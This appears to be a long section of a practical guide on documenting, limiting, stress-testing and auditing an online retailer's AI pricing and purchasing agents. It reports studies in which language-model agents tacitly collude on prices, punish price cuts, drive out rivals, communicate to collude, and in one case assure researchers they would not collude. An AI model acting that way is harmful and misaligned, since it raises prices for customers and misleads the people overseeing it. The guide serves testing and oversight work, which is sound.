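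They disagree about what counts as a good result. Suppose the pricing agent raises the kettle from $22 to $30, sales barely fall and profits rise as the vendor predicted. A reviewer using the bank approach might conclude that the agent works well. An antitrust reviewer would want to know why no rival undercut it. Because results that satisfy one reviewer can lead another to investigate, the retailer shouldn't let the team that measures the agent's profits decide alone whether its prices are acceptable.

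The CMA's advice to refine prompts quickly can also conflict with banks' practice of validating a model before using it. Since pricing agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording, a hastily written instruction to stop false discounts might make the agent slower to cut prices. The retailer can follow both by stopping the faulty behaviour immediately, for example by freezing the affected prices at a level it has checked, and testing the new prompt before it goes live.

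Testing how agents interact is another source of conflict. The most informative test for collusion would run the retailer's agent against its rival's actual agent. But arranging this with the rival would involve the kind of contact that antitrust programs exist to prevent, and could reveal each company's pricing strategy to the other. So the retailer will usually have to use simulated rivals based on public prices, which may behave differently from the real ones.

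### Which demands need an explanation

Most of these demands don't require anyone to explain the agent's reasons. The retailer can list the agent's data and permissions, cap its prices, test it, log its actions and switch it off without knowing why it chose $30 for a kettle. To check that the agent behaves as intended, the retailer mainly needs a written description of what the agent is supposed to do.

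Lewis Silkin go further and warn that an agent whose reasoning nobody can explain or challenge is a liability under consumer, contract and data protection law. That warning seems too broad for a price that every customer sees. A retailer generally doesn't have to justify an accurate price, and being able to explain a false discount doesn't make it lawful.

The warning is more convincing for decisions about individuals. Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including many refusals of credit. The deployer will have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank can do this if a conventional scoring model rejected someone for two missed payments. If a language model read three years of the customer's messages and then refused credit, the bank could list what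 the model had read but couldn't reliably explain why it refused. The bank could avoid the problem by letting the agent collect the documents and leaving the decision to the scoring model.

A business can also find a fault without knowing enough to correct it. The retailer can see that the agent priced a kettle at $3, but the cause might be a bad data feed, an ambiguous instruction or a change in the underlying model. The CMA's advice to refine the prompt works only if the prompt was at fault. If the logs don't show the cause, the retailer has to change one component at a time and rerun the case that failed, and it should keep a hard minimum price in case it has fixed the wrong thing.

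## Finding out what the agent is, what it sees and what it may do

The online retailer can learn a lot about its pricing agent before launch without understanding the language model inside it. Somebody wrote the agent's instructions, connected its data feeds and gave it access to the price database. The retailer can ask about all these decisions and check some of the answers itself.

### The pre-launch fact list

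| Fact | What to write down | Failure it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and instructions | What the agent tries to maximise, and the full text of its prompt | The agent pursues a goal the retailer never chose |
| Data sources | Each feed, who supplies it, whether it is public, and where the agent's outputs go | A rival's confidential data affect the retailer's prices, or its own data leak |
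| Model version and update schedule | The model's exact name, the date of its last change and the notice period for the next | The retailer relies on tests of a model that the agent no longer uses |
| Tools and permissions | Every system the agent can read or change, and which actions need approval | The agent makes a payment or publishes an advertisement that nobody expected |
| Use by rivals | Whether competing sellers use the product, and what the vendor shares between clients | The retailer mistakes a shared vendor's influence for ordinary competition |
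| Power to change any of these | Names or roles at the retailer, the vendor and the model developer | The agent's behaviour changes and nobody can find out when or why |

The prompt may not contain the agent's whole objective. Suppose the vendor's software scores each price by how close it is to rivals' average price. If the average for a kettle is $28, a price of $24 gets a poor score, even if it would bring in more profit. Bristows advises businesses to prohibit objectives that reward matching rivals' prices or avoiding undercutting. It also describes a formal warning from the Danish competition authority in May 2026 over an AI accounting assistant that compared its users' fees. In one example, the assistant suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charged less than the local average.

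**Data.** When the retailer checks what data its agent sees, it should include data that come through other agents. If its purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent that also deals with a rival, the purchasing agent could receive details of the rival's planned promotion. Greenberg Traurig suggests auditing flows of pricing, inventory and capacity data between agents, and requiring legal sign-off before an agent deals with a competitor's system.

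**Model version.** Model developers offer dated versions, which should stay the same, and aliases, which point to whichever version the developer currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek has kept the alias "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 while repeatedly upgrading the model behind it. A dated name is safer, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that the configuration of the model behind it can still drift.

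In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how well test results held up after a year. Language models acted as investors and chose how much money to put into a startup. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. A year later, providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the channel used for testing. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths its original size. Every model tested in either year had this preference, so the old result was still right about the direction of the preference but not its size.

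Small changes in behaviour can be hard to notice. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that for months follows an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first, then occasionally ignores it after an unannounced update. There is no error message, so the fault continues for weeks.

**Permissions.** The same product can need approval for every action or for none, depending on its settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents. Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a database changes, can run without it. The retailer should therefore check the settings in its own account and the access rights that its systems give the agent.

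**Rivals.** The retailer shouldn't ask its rivals which software they use, because asking could create legal risk. It can instead read the vendor's published client list and ask whether any competing seller uses the product. The vendor may refuse to name clients, but it can answer yes or no and explain what data it pools. Rivals that use different vendors may still rely on the same underlying model, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied used GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

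The vendor can edit the prompt and the model developer can update the model, so the retailer needs a contact at the vendor who will report both kinds of change. The retailer should also keep a dated record of its own changes.

### What each level of access can establish

| Level of access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | What the agent does in the cases the business observes or tests | Why it does so, and what it would do in other cases |
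| Configuration, logs and documentation | What information the agent received, which tools it used and what had changed beforehand | Why the model turned that information into that decision |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the model) and training data | Whether something in the training probably contributed to the behaviour | How rivals will respond, and often the exact cause, because the methods are approximate |

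A tester can catch many bad prices from an agent's inputs and outputs alone, but often can't find their cause. Someone who sees only outputs can't examine a system's parts separately (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). If the agent never prices a kettle below $25, for example, the language model may be choosing higher prices or the vendor may have added a filter that blocks lower ones. A tester with access to the configuration could find out which in minutes.

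*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) compares the three levels of access using an invented case. A financial advice firm's agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. A regulator with access only to outputs can confirm the pattern but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it. The firm, which has the prompts, logs and stored documents, can show that a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured. Only the model's provider can trace the steering to corrupted training examples.

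Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the firm's position the most common one in practice. A business that buys a finished agent often has less access, because the vendor may keep the prompt and the logs to itself. The online retailer has all the prices and sales, its own settings and whatever documents the vendor provides. This covers the first level and part of the second.

A business has little chance of seeing an agent's training data or model internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even outside evaluators of leading AI companies rarely, if ever, get access to either.

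Some evidence at the second level disappears unless the business arranges to keep it. The full text a model receives before a decision, including any retrieved documents, is usually lost once the model has responded. Before the agent starts work, the retailer therefore has to settle what the vendor will log.

Vendors may use the same label for different things. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to logs and configuration, while Casper and colleagues use it for partial access to a model's internals. A retailer offered grey-box access should ask exactly what it will receive.

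### What vendors disclose

Public documents will fill in only part of the fact list. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were much larger for safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty, and larger still for the 13 enterprise agents, at 69 of 104. Several counts bear directly on what a deployer needs:

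- 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.
- 23 had no information about testing by third parties.
- 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that act autonomously had none.
- 10 provided detailed records of the agent's actions along with its visible reasoning.

The index covers only general-purpose agents, so a specialised pricing agent wouldn't qualify. It also relies on public information, and vendors may tell paying customers more. But when invited to correct their entries, the companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

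Model developers aren't much more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, although 55 of the indicators were new and others were stricter. All 13 companies published a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions, which makes it harder for a vendor to know which version it is using. Companies earned an average of 15% of the points for disclosing the size, content and availability of their training data.

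IBM scored 95 overall, including every point for training data and computing power, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers can evidently publish much of this information if they want to. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, so a vendor that cares about disclosure has some choice of models.

Abraham and Bucknall studied how nine developers handled model updates. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could keep unchanged, and only two published a central list of the version each alias currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in use was the one described in its safety documents. If a vendor answers the retailer's questions by forwarding the developer's safety report, that report is therefore weak evidence about the retailer's own agent.

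### Contract terms that fill the gaps

The retailer can ask the vendor to promise what public documents don't provide. Large customers are more likely to get these terms, so a small retailer needs a fallback for each term.

| Term | What to ask for | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Advance warning of changes to the model, prompt or data sources, and a fixed model version where possible | Run the same test cases regularly and look for differences |
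| Log access | An exportable record of each decision, with the model version and everything the model received | Record every price, the time and the data the retailer supplied |
| Audit rights | Permission to test the agent, and an independent check of data flows | Ask for an existing auditor's report, and test through ordinary use |
| Warranty about rivals' data | A signed promise that the agent neither uses rivals' confidential data nor was trained on them | Choose another product |

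**Notice.** A vendor can't reliably give more notice of changes to the underlying model than it receives. Facchini found that model providers promised between zero and six months' notice, in documents they could edit at any time, and missed the promised period in both cases that could be checked. But the vendor controls its own prompt and data feeds, so it could reasonably promise 30 days' notice of planned changes to those. For the underlying model, it could promise to pass on any announcement within one working day and to keep the retailer on the old version for as long as the provider offers it.

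**Logs.** Cost is a weak reason for the vendor to refuse to provide logs. The agent's 20,000 daily price changes produce 7.3 million records a year. At 10 kilobytes each, they total 73 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Confidentiality is a better objection, because the logs might reveal the vendor's methods or other clients' data. But if they do contain other clients' data, the retailer urgently needs to know.

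**Audit rights.** An independent auditor can inspect the vendor's data flows and report only whether they match the vendor's description, so the retailer never sees trade secrets. The retailer needs explicit permission to test. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive use in ways that could discourage outside testing. The vendor should confirm that its own agreement with the developer allows the retailer's tests.

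A warranty lets the retailer claim its losses from the vendor if the vendor's promise is false. The vendor probably can't vouch for everything in the underlying language model, but it can vouch for its own data feeds and any training it did. If it won't, the retailer should turn down the deal, because competition law may treat the retailer as knowing what it could reasonably have expected.

A provider's refusal to give notice of model changes is easier to accept, because a business can detect changes from outside. Some services return the probabilities that a model assigned to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these can reveal even a single step of additional training, but only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned them. *You've Changed* (2025) detects changes from the generated text alone, though it can't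 determine whether a model change caused a particular fault. Such methods suit honest but unannounced updates. However, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites research that found software checks unreliable against subtle substitutions of one model for another.

A small buyer could also run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. The model would then change only when the buyer replaced it, so the buyer wouldn't have to rely on a vendor for notice of changes. The buyer would also have its own logs, but this approach needs technical staff that a small retailer may not have. A cheaper option is to let the vendor's agent recommend prices for a few hundred products and have an employee enter them.

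### Limits that reduce what the retailer must know

A limit on the agent's authority caps the damage from some faults, including ones nobody has thought of. If the agent can't sell a kettle below its $20 cost, the retailer won't lose $17 on each one, however the agent reacts to a corrupted data feed. Separate software, rather than a written instruction, has to enforce the limit.

Bristows recommends deciding whether an agent may recommend, approve or execute decisions, with stricter controls where it can influence prices. The online retailer could let its pricing agent execute changes within these limits, and set similar ones for its purchasing agent:

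- **Price floor:** the product's cost, so $20 for the kettle. Clearance sales below cost need a manager's approval.
- **Price ceiling:** 40% above cost, so $28 for the kettle.
- **Approval threshold:** a manager must approve any price more than 10% above or below the previous day's.
- **Shop-wide limit:** if the average price across all products moves by more than 3% in a day, the software blocks further changes until someone has checked them.
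- **Spending caps:** the purchasing agent can spend up to $5,000 per order and $20,000 per day, and only with approved suppliers.

If 1% of the agent's price changes crossed the approval threshold, a manager would have 200 a day to review. At 30 seconds each, that would take 100 minutes, which is manageable. Setting the threshold so that 5% of changes crossed it might catch more mistakes but could produce more requests than anyone would read carefully.

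The shop-wide limit covers faults that look harmless on any single product. Suppose the retailer sells 10,000 items a day at an average of $25. A 5% cut to every price wouldn't need approval, but it would cost $12,500 a day if sales didn't rise.

The agent could still raise prices gradually without triggering either control. At 2% a day, the kettle would go from $25 to its $28 ceiling in six days. The purchasing agent could spend $600,000 in 30 days without exceeding its daily cap, so the retailer should also set a monthly budget.

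The limits also do little to prevent collusion. If both shops in the earlier example had a $28 ceiling, their agents could settle on that price, and customers would still pay $800 a day more than at the competitive price of $20. A lower ceiling would help customers more, but the retailer would have to raise it whenever its costs rose. A floor based on rivals' prices instead of the retailer's own costs could make collusion worse, because the agent couldn't undercut those rivals.

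A price within the limits can still break the law. The agent could use a rival's confidential plans to choose $26, or charge $24 and falsely advertise a reduction from $40. The retailer can prevent the false discount by having its website take the earlier price from sales records and not letting the agent edit that price.

Finally, a limit can fail if the data behind it is wrong. If someone enters the kettle's cost as $2 instead of $20, the floor falls to $2 and the agent can sell at a heavy loss. The retailer should take costs from its accounting system, block the agent and the vendor from editing them, and require a second person to confirm any large change.

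## Testing the agent before launch

Limits on an agent's authority cap some losses, but they don't show how the agent will behave within them. The online retailer can test this by putting the agent in a simulated market, where it sets prices against software rivals and no real customer pays. The test measures what the agent does, so it works even if the retailer can't see how the agent makes decisions. The vendor has to supply a copy with the same model, prompt, data format and memory as the live version.

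### Building a simulated market

The simulation needs a demand model, which is a formula that predicts how much each shop sells at any combination of prices. In the earlier kettle example, every customer bought from the cheaper shop. In practice some people prefer one shop for its delivery or returns policy, so a small price cut attracts only some of the other shop's customers. With two shops, a simple formula for this is:

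**Kettles sold per day = 45 − 4 × own price + 3 × rival's price**

As before, each kettle costs a shop $20 and no customer will pay more than $30. If both shops charge $25, each sells 20 kettles. If one shop then raises its price by $1, it loses four sales and its rival gains three.

The retailer can estimate its own formula from its past prices, its past sales and its rivals' public prices. The estimate will be better if some past price changes were random. Otherwise, price rises that coincided with busy periods can make customers seem not to care about price. The retailer can't see its rivals' sales, so it should try several assumptions about them.

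It then needs two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, a set of prices at which no shop can earn more by changing only its own price. With these numbers, a shop's most profitable price is (125 + 3 × rival's price) ÷ 8. Both shops satisfy this formula at $25, where each sells 20 kettles a day at a profit of $5 per kettle, or $100 a day. The $25 price is higher than the $20 in the earlier example because customers are less willing to switch.

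The joint-monopoly benchmark is the price that a single owner of both shops would choose. Here it is $30. At that price, each shop sells 15 kettles and earns $150. Each shop would still have an incentive to undercut the other. If one cut its price to $27, it would earn $189 that day and its rival only $60.

Before adding rivals, the retailer should check that the agent can find a profitable price when it is the only seller, because an incompetent agent can look competitive by accident. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran this check on five then-current models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and the other models never reached it.

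The retailer can then run the agent against several kinds of rival, such as a copy of the agent, an agent that uses a different language model, a shop that always undercuts and one that follows every price change. The retailer can't simulate all 5,000 products, but it could choose ten that differ in their margins and number of competitors.

### The profit-gain index

The profit-gain index measures how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

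**Index = (observed profit − Nash profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − Nash profit)**

Suppose the two kettle agents settle on a price of about $27.40, where each shop earns about $130 a day. The Nash profit is $100 and the monopoly profit is $150, so the index is (130 − 100) ÷ (150 − 100), or 0.6. The agents have gained 60% of the extra profit a monopolist could earn. An index of 0 means competitive profits, and a negative index means the shops earn less than they would under normal competition.

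The index is only as accurate as the demand model. If the true Nash profit were $115, the same $130 profit would give an index of 0.43. The retailer should calculate the index under several plausible assumptions about demand. It should also run some tests without its own price limits, because the limits can hide what the agent would otherwise do. With the $28 ceiling suggested earlier, two agents charging the same price could never score above 0.72.

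Prices can be high even when the index is low. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested two GPT-5-mini agents in a market with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. The agents settled at $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price, but the index comes to only about 0.14 because so many customers would refuse to pay that much. The retailer should therefore report prices next to the index.

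Testing also needs many runs. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) shows three simulations of two pricing algorithms with identical settings. One ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. If an agent has a 10% chance of settling on a high price, five runs will miss the problem 59% of the time, and 30 runs will miss it 4% of the time.

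Thirty runs of 300 rounds with two agents require 18,000 pricing decisions. Testing five prompts this way would take 90,000, about as many as the retailer's agent normally makes in four and a half days.

### From learning algorithms to language models

Economists ran tests like these before language models could set prices. In a 2020 experiment that most later work builds on, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. Without being told to collude, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts for several rounds.

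It wasn't clear how much this mattered in practice, because such programs need long and costly training. Other learning algorithms can also be slow. In the simulations in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, algorithms that learned only from their own results took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. At the online retailer's pace of four price changes per product per day, 100,000 rounds would take 68 years.

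Language models don't need this training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds, which would take the retailer 75 days. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, kept notes for itself, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both prompts led to prices above the competitive level.

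A repeat of the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 produced an average profit of 27.19, compared with a Nash profit of 22.29 and a monopoly profit of 33.75, for an index of 0.43. Newer models therefore haven't removed the problem. In a separate simulation, published by Stanford Computational Antitrust, Neves and Bussmann found that language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to.

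A retailer can't replace such a test by asking the agent what it will do. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it assured them it wouldn't.

### Stress testing the prompt

The two prompts in the GPT-4 experiment differed by only a few lines. One included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more of a product. Agents given the first prompt charged substantially more and earned close to monopoly profits. The index was about 0.55 with the second prompt.

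The wording of the second prompt seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to, since it didn't give them any new information. When the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, all the agents said yes, whichever prompt they had.

A correction that seems sensible can also fail to lower prices. In theory, sellers who care less about future profits have less reason to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues therefore told agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

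Keppo and colleagues had more success with a stronger version of this instruction. They ran each set-up ten times, using agents built on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Two agents instructed to value future profits settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, while two that considered only immediate profit reached the competitive price. A 22% increase is large in this market, where it gives a profit-gain index of about 0.9.

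In one test, two GPT-5-mini agents that valued future profits charged about $1.04 instead of $2.31 when told to avoid collusion. The lower price was good for customers, but each unit cost $1, so the sellers made almost no money. A business that saw these results would probably remove or soften the instruction, and would then need to test the new wording.

To follow the CMA's advice on stress testing, the retailer can change one phrase at a time and keep everything else in the simulation the same. It should test changes its managers might make and any anti-collusion instruction it plans to use.

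The agent's own notes deserve the same treatment, because they become part of its next prompt. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. A test that starts with empty notes may therefore not show how the agent behaves after months of writing them.

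### How many rivals, and which kind

Collusion is usually harder with more sellers, because each has more customers to gain from a price cut. In markets of two, three, four and five identical agents, Keppo and colleagues reported prices 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. They used $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, as the benchmark for every market. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the table gives percentages recalculated for each market size using their demand formula.

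| Number of sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The five sellers never settled on a stable price, and their $1.51 is the average of the lowest prices in the final round. More sellers still help after the correction, but five agents look considerably less competitive than the reported 3% suggests. Adding a third seller, however, made things worse, which matters to the online retailer because it has two main rivals.

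Differences between agents also brought prices closer to the competitive level in most cases. When only one of two agents could see its rival's past prices, prices fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. When a language-model agent competed against a Q-learning program, prices ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left prices 21% above it, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

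These effects may be weaker with other models. With GPT-5-mini, limiting one agent's data reduced the difference only from 57% to 42%, though this comparison used five runs per set-up. The retailer shouldn't assume it is safe just because its rivals use different software.

Simple rivals can make collusion easier. *How language model agents reshape price competition* describes a run in which a language-model agent competed against a program that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell. The agent matched the program's price from round 3, so both kept selling and the program kept raising its price. Both reached the highest allowed price in round 21.

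When undercut by a faster-learning algorithm, the same kind of agent kept its price high for about 200 rounds before lowering it. A 100-round test would have missed the change.

### Data and timing

Agents with similar models can behave very differently if they receive information in different forms. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, an agent that read the raw price history and set a price every round kept prices high when competing against a copy of itself. When the agents instead read a summary and updated their pricing plans every 25 rounds, competition pushed prices close to cost.

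The researchers then changed one feature at a time and ran each version five times. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history reduced prices the most, while the form of the agent's answer made little difference. They concluded that an auditor can't assess such an agent from its prompt and underlying model alone.

Hiding rivals' prices can help with one type of pricing agent and hurt with another, so the retailer has to test the type it uses. Wu and Zeevi studied conventional algorithms that estimate demand from past sales. If all sellers ignored each other's prices and experimented too little with their own, prices could settle well above the competitive level. If at least one seller included its rivals' prices in its estimates, the market moved to the competitive outcome.

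The timing of price updates also affects collusion. Most simulations have all sellers set prices at the same time, which real shops rarely do. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learning programs update their prices at random times and varied how often the updates coincided. Collusion weakened when they coincided less often. It survived much better if each program could see its rival's current price than if it saw only an average of recent prices.

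The retailer's agent reads current public prices, so irregular timing may not protect it much. It is also unclear how far results for Q-learning apply to language models. The simplest solution is to run the simulation on the agent's real schedule.

Conjeaud and colleagues also ran a test the retailer could use. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price and recorded how the other responded. If the retailer's agent answers a rival's cut from $28 to $26 by dropping to $21 for ten rounds and then returning to $28, it may be punishing the rival. To rule out an ordinary competitive response, the retailer can compare the agent's price in each round with the price the demand model predicts would be most profitable.

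### Tests for driving out a rival

An agent can also harm competition by charging too little. *The Role of Information and Algorithms in Digital Markets* (Parekh, 2025) describes an experiment, conducted with Arina Nikandrova, in which GPT-4.1 agents controlled an established company and potential entrants. The agents chose how much to produce over 300 rounds, with ten runs of each version. The established company's agent learned to produce enough to keep rivals out, but it was less good at maximising profit. It could be aggressive even when sharing the market was a workable strategy. The CMA cites this work as a reason for businesses to understand the technology they use.

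A tester who relies on the profit-gain index could mistake this behaviour for strong competition. Suppose the retailer's agent cuts the kettle price to $20. The retailer earns nothing, so its index is −2, and a small rival can earn at most about $39 a day. A rival that needs $50 a day to stay open will close, and the agent can then raise the price to $30.

To check for this, the retailer can run the same market with a rival that closes when it earns too little and with one that never closes. If the agent charges $20 only against the rival that can close, the retailer should investigate before launch. The $20 price floor suggested earlier wouldn't prevent this strategy.

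### Buying, negotiating and running a shop

Purchasing agents need different tests, because a low price is good for the business. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two agents valued an item equally and the higher bidder paid its own bid. In the competitive outcome, both bid the full value and make no profit. Agents told in their prompts that lower bids mean higher profits earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. The retailer might welcome the 11.5% profit, but the seller would lose money because its buyers had stopped competing.

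Agents can also avoid competition by specialising. In an experiment in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025), agents with a neutral prompt divided up production within two rounds, while those with a competitive prompt took five rounds to partly specialise. A test that recorded only prices could miss this, so the retailer should also record which products its purchasing agent stops ordering.

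*Institutional AI* (2026) reports Affonso's finding that platforms and sellers can independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents and harm consumers. The retailer can test its purchasing agent for such biases by showing it the same offers in a different order or with different descriptions. If the agent's choice changes in 30 of 100 cases, suppliers could learn to influence it without offering a better deal.

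To test a negotiating agent, the retailer can invent suppliers and set the lowest price each will accept. For example, if a supplier will accept $18 for a kettle and the agent may pay up to $22, there is $4 to divide. An agent that pays $21 has won only a quarter of it. The retailer can run 100 such negotiations and compare the agent's results with those of another model and the retailer's human buyers. This comparison is important because people in Anthropic's marketplace experiment didn't notice when they had the weaker agent. The retailer should also check whether the agent reveals its $22 limit or agrees to terms it has no authority to accept.

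Tests of separate tasks can miss problems that arise when one agent handles stock, suppliers, prices and refunds for months. Some developers therefore build larger simulations. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace lets buying and selling agents deal with each other, and Andon Labs' Vending-Bench has an agent run a simulated vending machine business. Fish and colleagues report that in a 2026 Andon Labs experiment, agents that could communicate did so to collude. If the retailer's agent will be able to send emails after launch, it should therefore be able to send them in the simulation.

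The choice of model can affect these results. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about models from 2025, describes auction games in which a separate language model scored the agents' conduct for illegality. The share of games scoring at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The ranking is weak evidence because an AI judge isn't a court and the models are old, but the size of the range is still a good reason to test the exact model the vendor uses.

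### What a pass supports

Suppose the retailer's agent scores below 0.1 in 29 of 30 runs with every prompt and rival. This is good evidence that the agent doesn't readily settle on high prices under the test conditions. None of the guidance described earlier sets an acceptable score, so the retailer should choose its threshold before seeing the results. It should also examine the failed run, since the live agent will price thousands of products and could repeat a rare failure many times.

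The largest gap in testing is that the retailer doesn't know what software its rivals use. In the DeepSeek experiments, changing only the rival moved the price from 2% to 22% above the competitive level. Testing against more kinds of rival narrows this gap, but a real competitor may still behave differently from all of them or change its software a week after the test.

A simulation can leave out important features of the market. The kettle formula, for example, has no stock shortages, advertising or customers who remember last month's price. An agent might compete hard in the simulation but raise its real prices whenever a rival runs out of stock. The retailer can add the missing features it knows about, but it may discover some of the others only by auditing real prices after launch.

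A failed test can overstate the risk, because two copies of an agent may collude in a simulation even though the agent would compete against the retailer's actual rivals. But the failure shows that the agent can collude, and correcting the prompt before launch takes little work. If no prompt solves the problem, the retailer can change which data the agent receives, limit it to recommending prices, or choose another product.

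### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version of the agent and the kind of market tested, so the retailer should repeat the relevant tests when either changes.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | Repeat every test, starting with the agent as the only seller |
| The prompt, or how the agent keeps notes | Repeat the prompt and rival tests |
| The data the agent sees, or its form | Repeat the rival tests, with and without the new data |
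| How often the agent or a main rival changes prices | Repeat the rival tests on the new schedule |
| The number of rivals, or signs that one has automated its pricing | Recalculate the benchmarks and add the new kind of rival |
| Costs or demand move outside the tested range | Re-estimate the demand model and repeat the rival tests |
| Real prices or profits fall outside the range in the simulation | Find out what the simulation left out, then repeat the tests |

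To catch unannounced changes, the retailer should also rerun a fixed set of cases every week, as the bank in the earlier example did with old accounts. If an average price that usually varies by 1% moves by 5%, a full test is worth running.

Until the new version passes the tests, the retailer should keep using the old one if the vendor still offers it. Otherwise, the retailer can have an employee approve the prices the new version recommends, starting with the products that bring in the most revenue. It can keep the other products at prices it has already checked.

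## Auditing prices and results while the agent runs

Real rivals and customers don't follow a formula, so the online retailer can learn things from its agent's actual prices that no simulated market would show. Most of the records are already on its own systems, but they cover only situations that have come up.

### Simple screens

A screen is a quick calculation that picks out products for a closer look. The retailer could run several every week, starting with the margin, which is the price minus the unit cost. If a kettle still costs the retailer $20 but its price has risen from $25 to $30, the margin has doubled.

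Margins also rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. DICE, a competition economics institute in Düsseldorf, reports that German petrol margins rose by an average of about six cents a litre after a new rule on fuel prices took effect. A petrol station that had installed pricing software in the same month could easily have blamed the software for the increase.

A price that stays the same when costs change is another warning sign. Under the simulated market's demand formula, if the kettle's cost fell from $20 to $16, the competitive price would fall from $25 to $21.80. A single owner of both shops would keep charging $30, the most any customer will pay. But a price may be stable only because someone told the agent to avoid frequent changes.

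The retailer can also measure how quickly its agent follows a rival's price cuts and, separately, its price rises. The faster the agent matches a cut, the less the rival gains from it. Suppose both shops charge $30 and earn $150 a day. If the rival cuts its price to $27, it earns $189 a day until the agent matches the cut, and then both shops earn $126. If the agent takes two weeks to respond, the rival gains $546 in that time. If the agent responds within an hour, the rival gains less than $2 and then earns $24 a day less than before the cut, so it has little reason to cut its price.

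However, competitive shops also match their rivals' price cuts. Fast matching is more worrying if the agent rarely cuts prices first and has earned higher margins since it took over pricing.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence that pricing software can weaken competition comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

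No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a shorter article of the same name. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four behaviours changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

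Stations that buy software may differ in other ways that affect margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted it. A brand's headquarters may subsidise software for all its stations, and that decision shouldn't depend on any one station's manager.

They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had. Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

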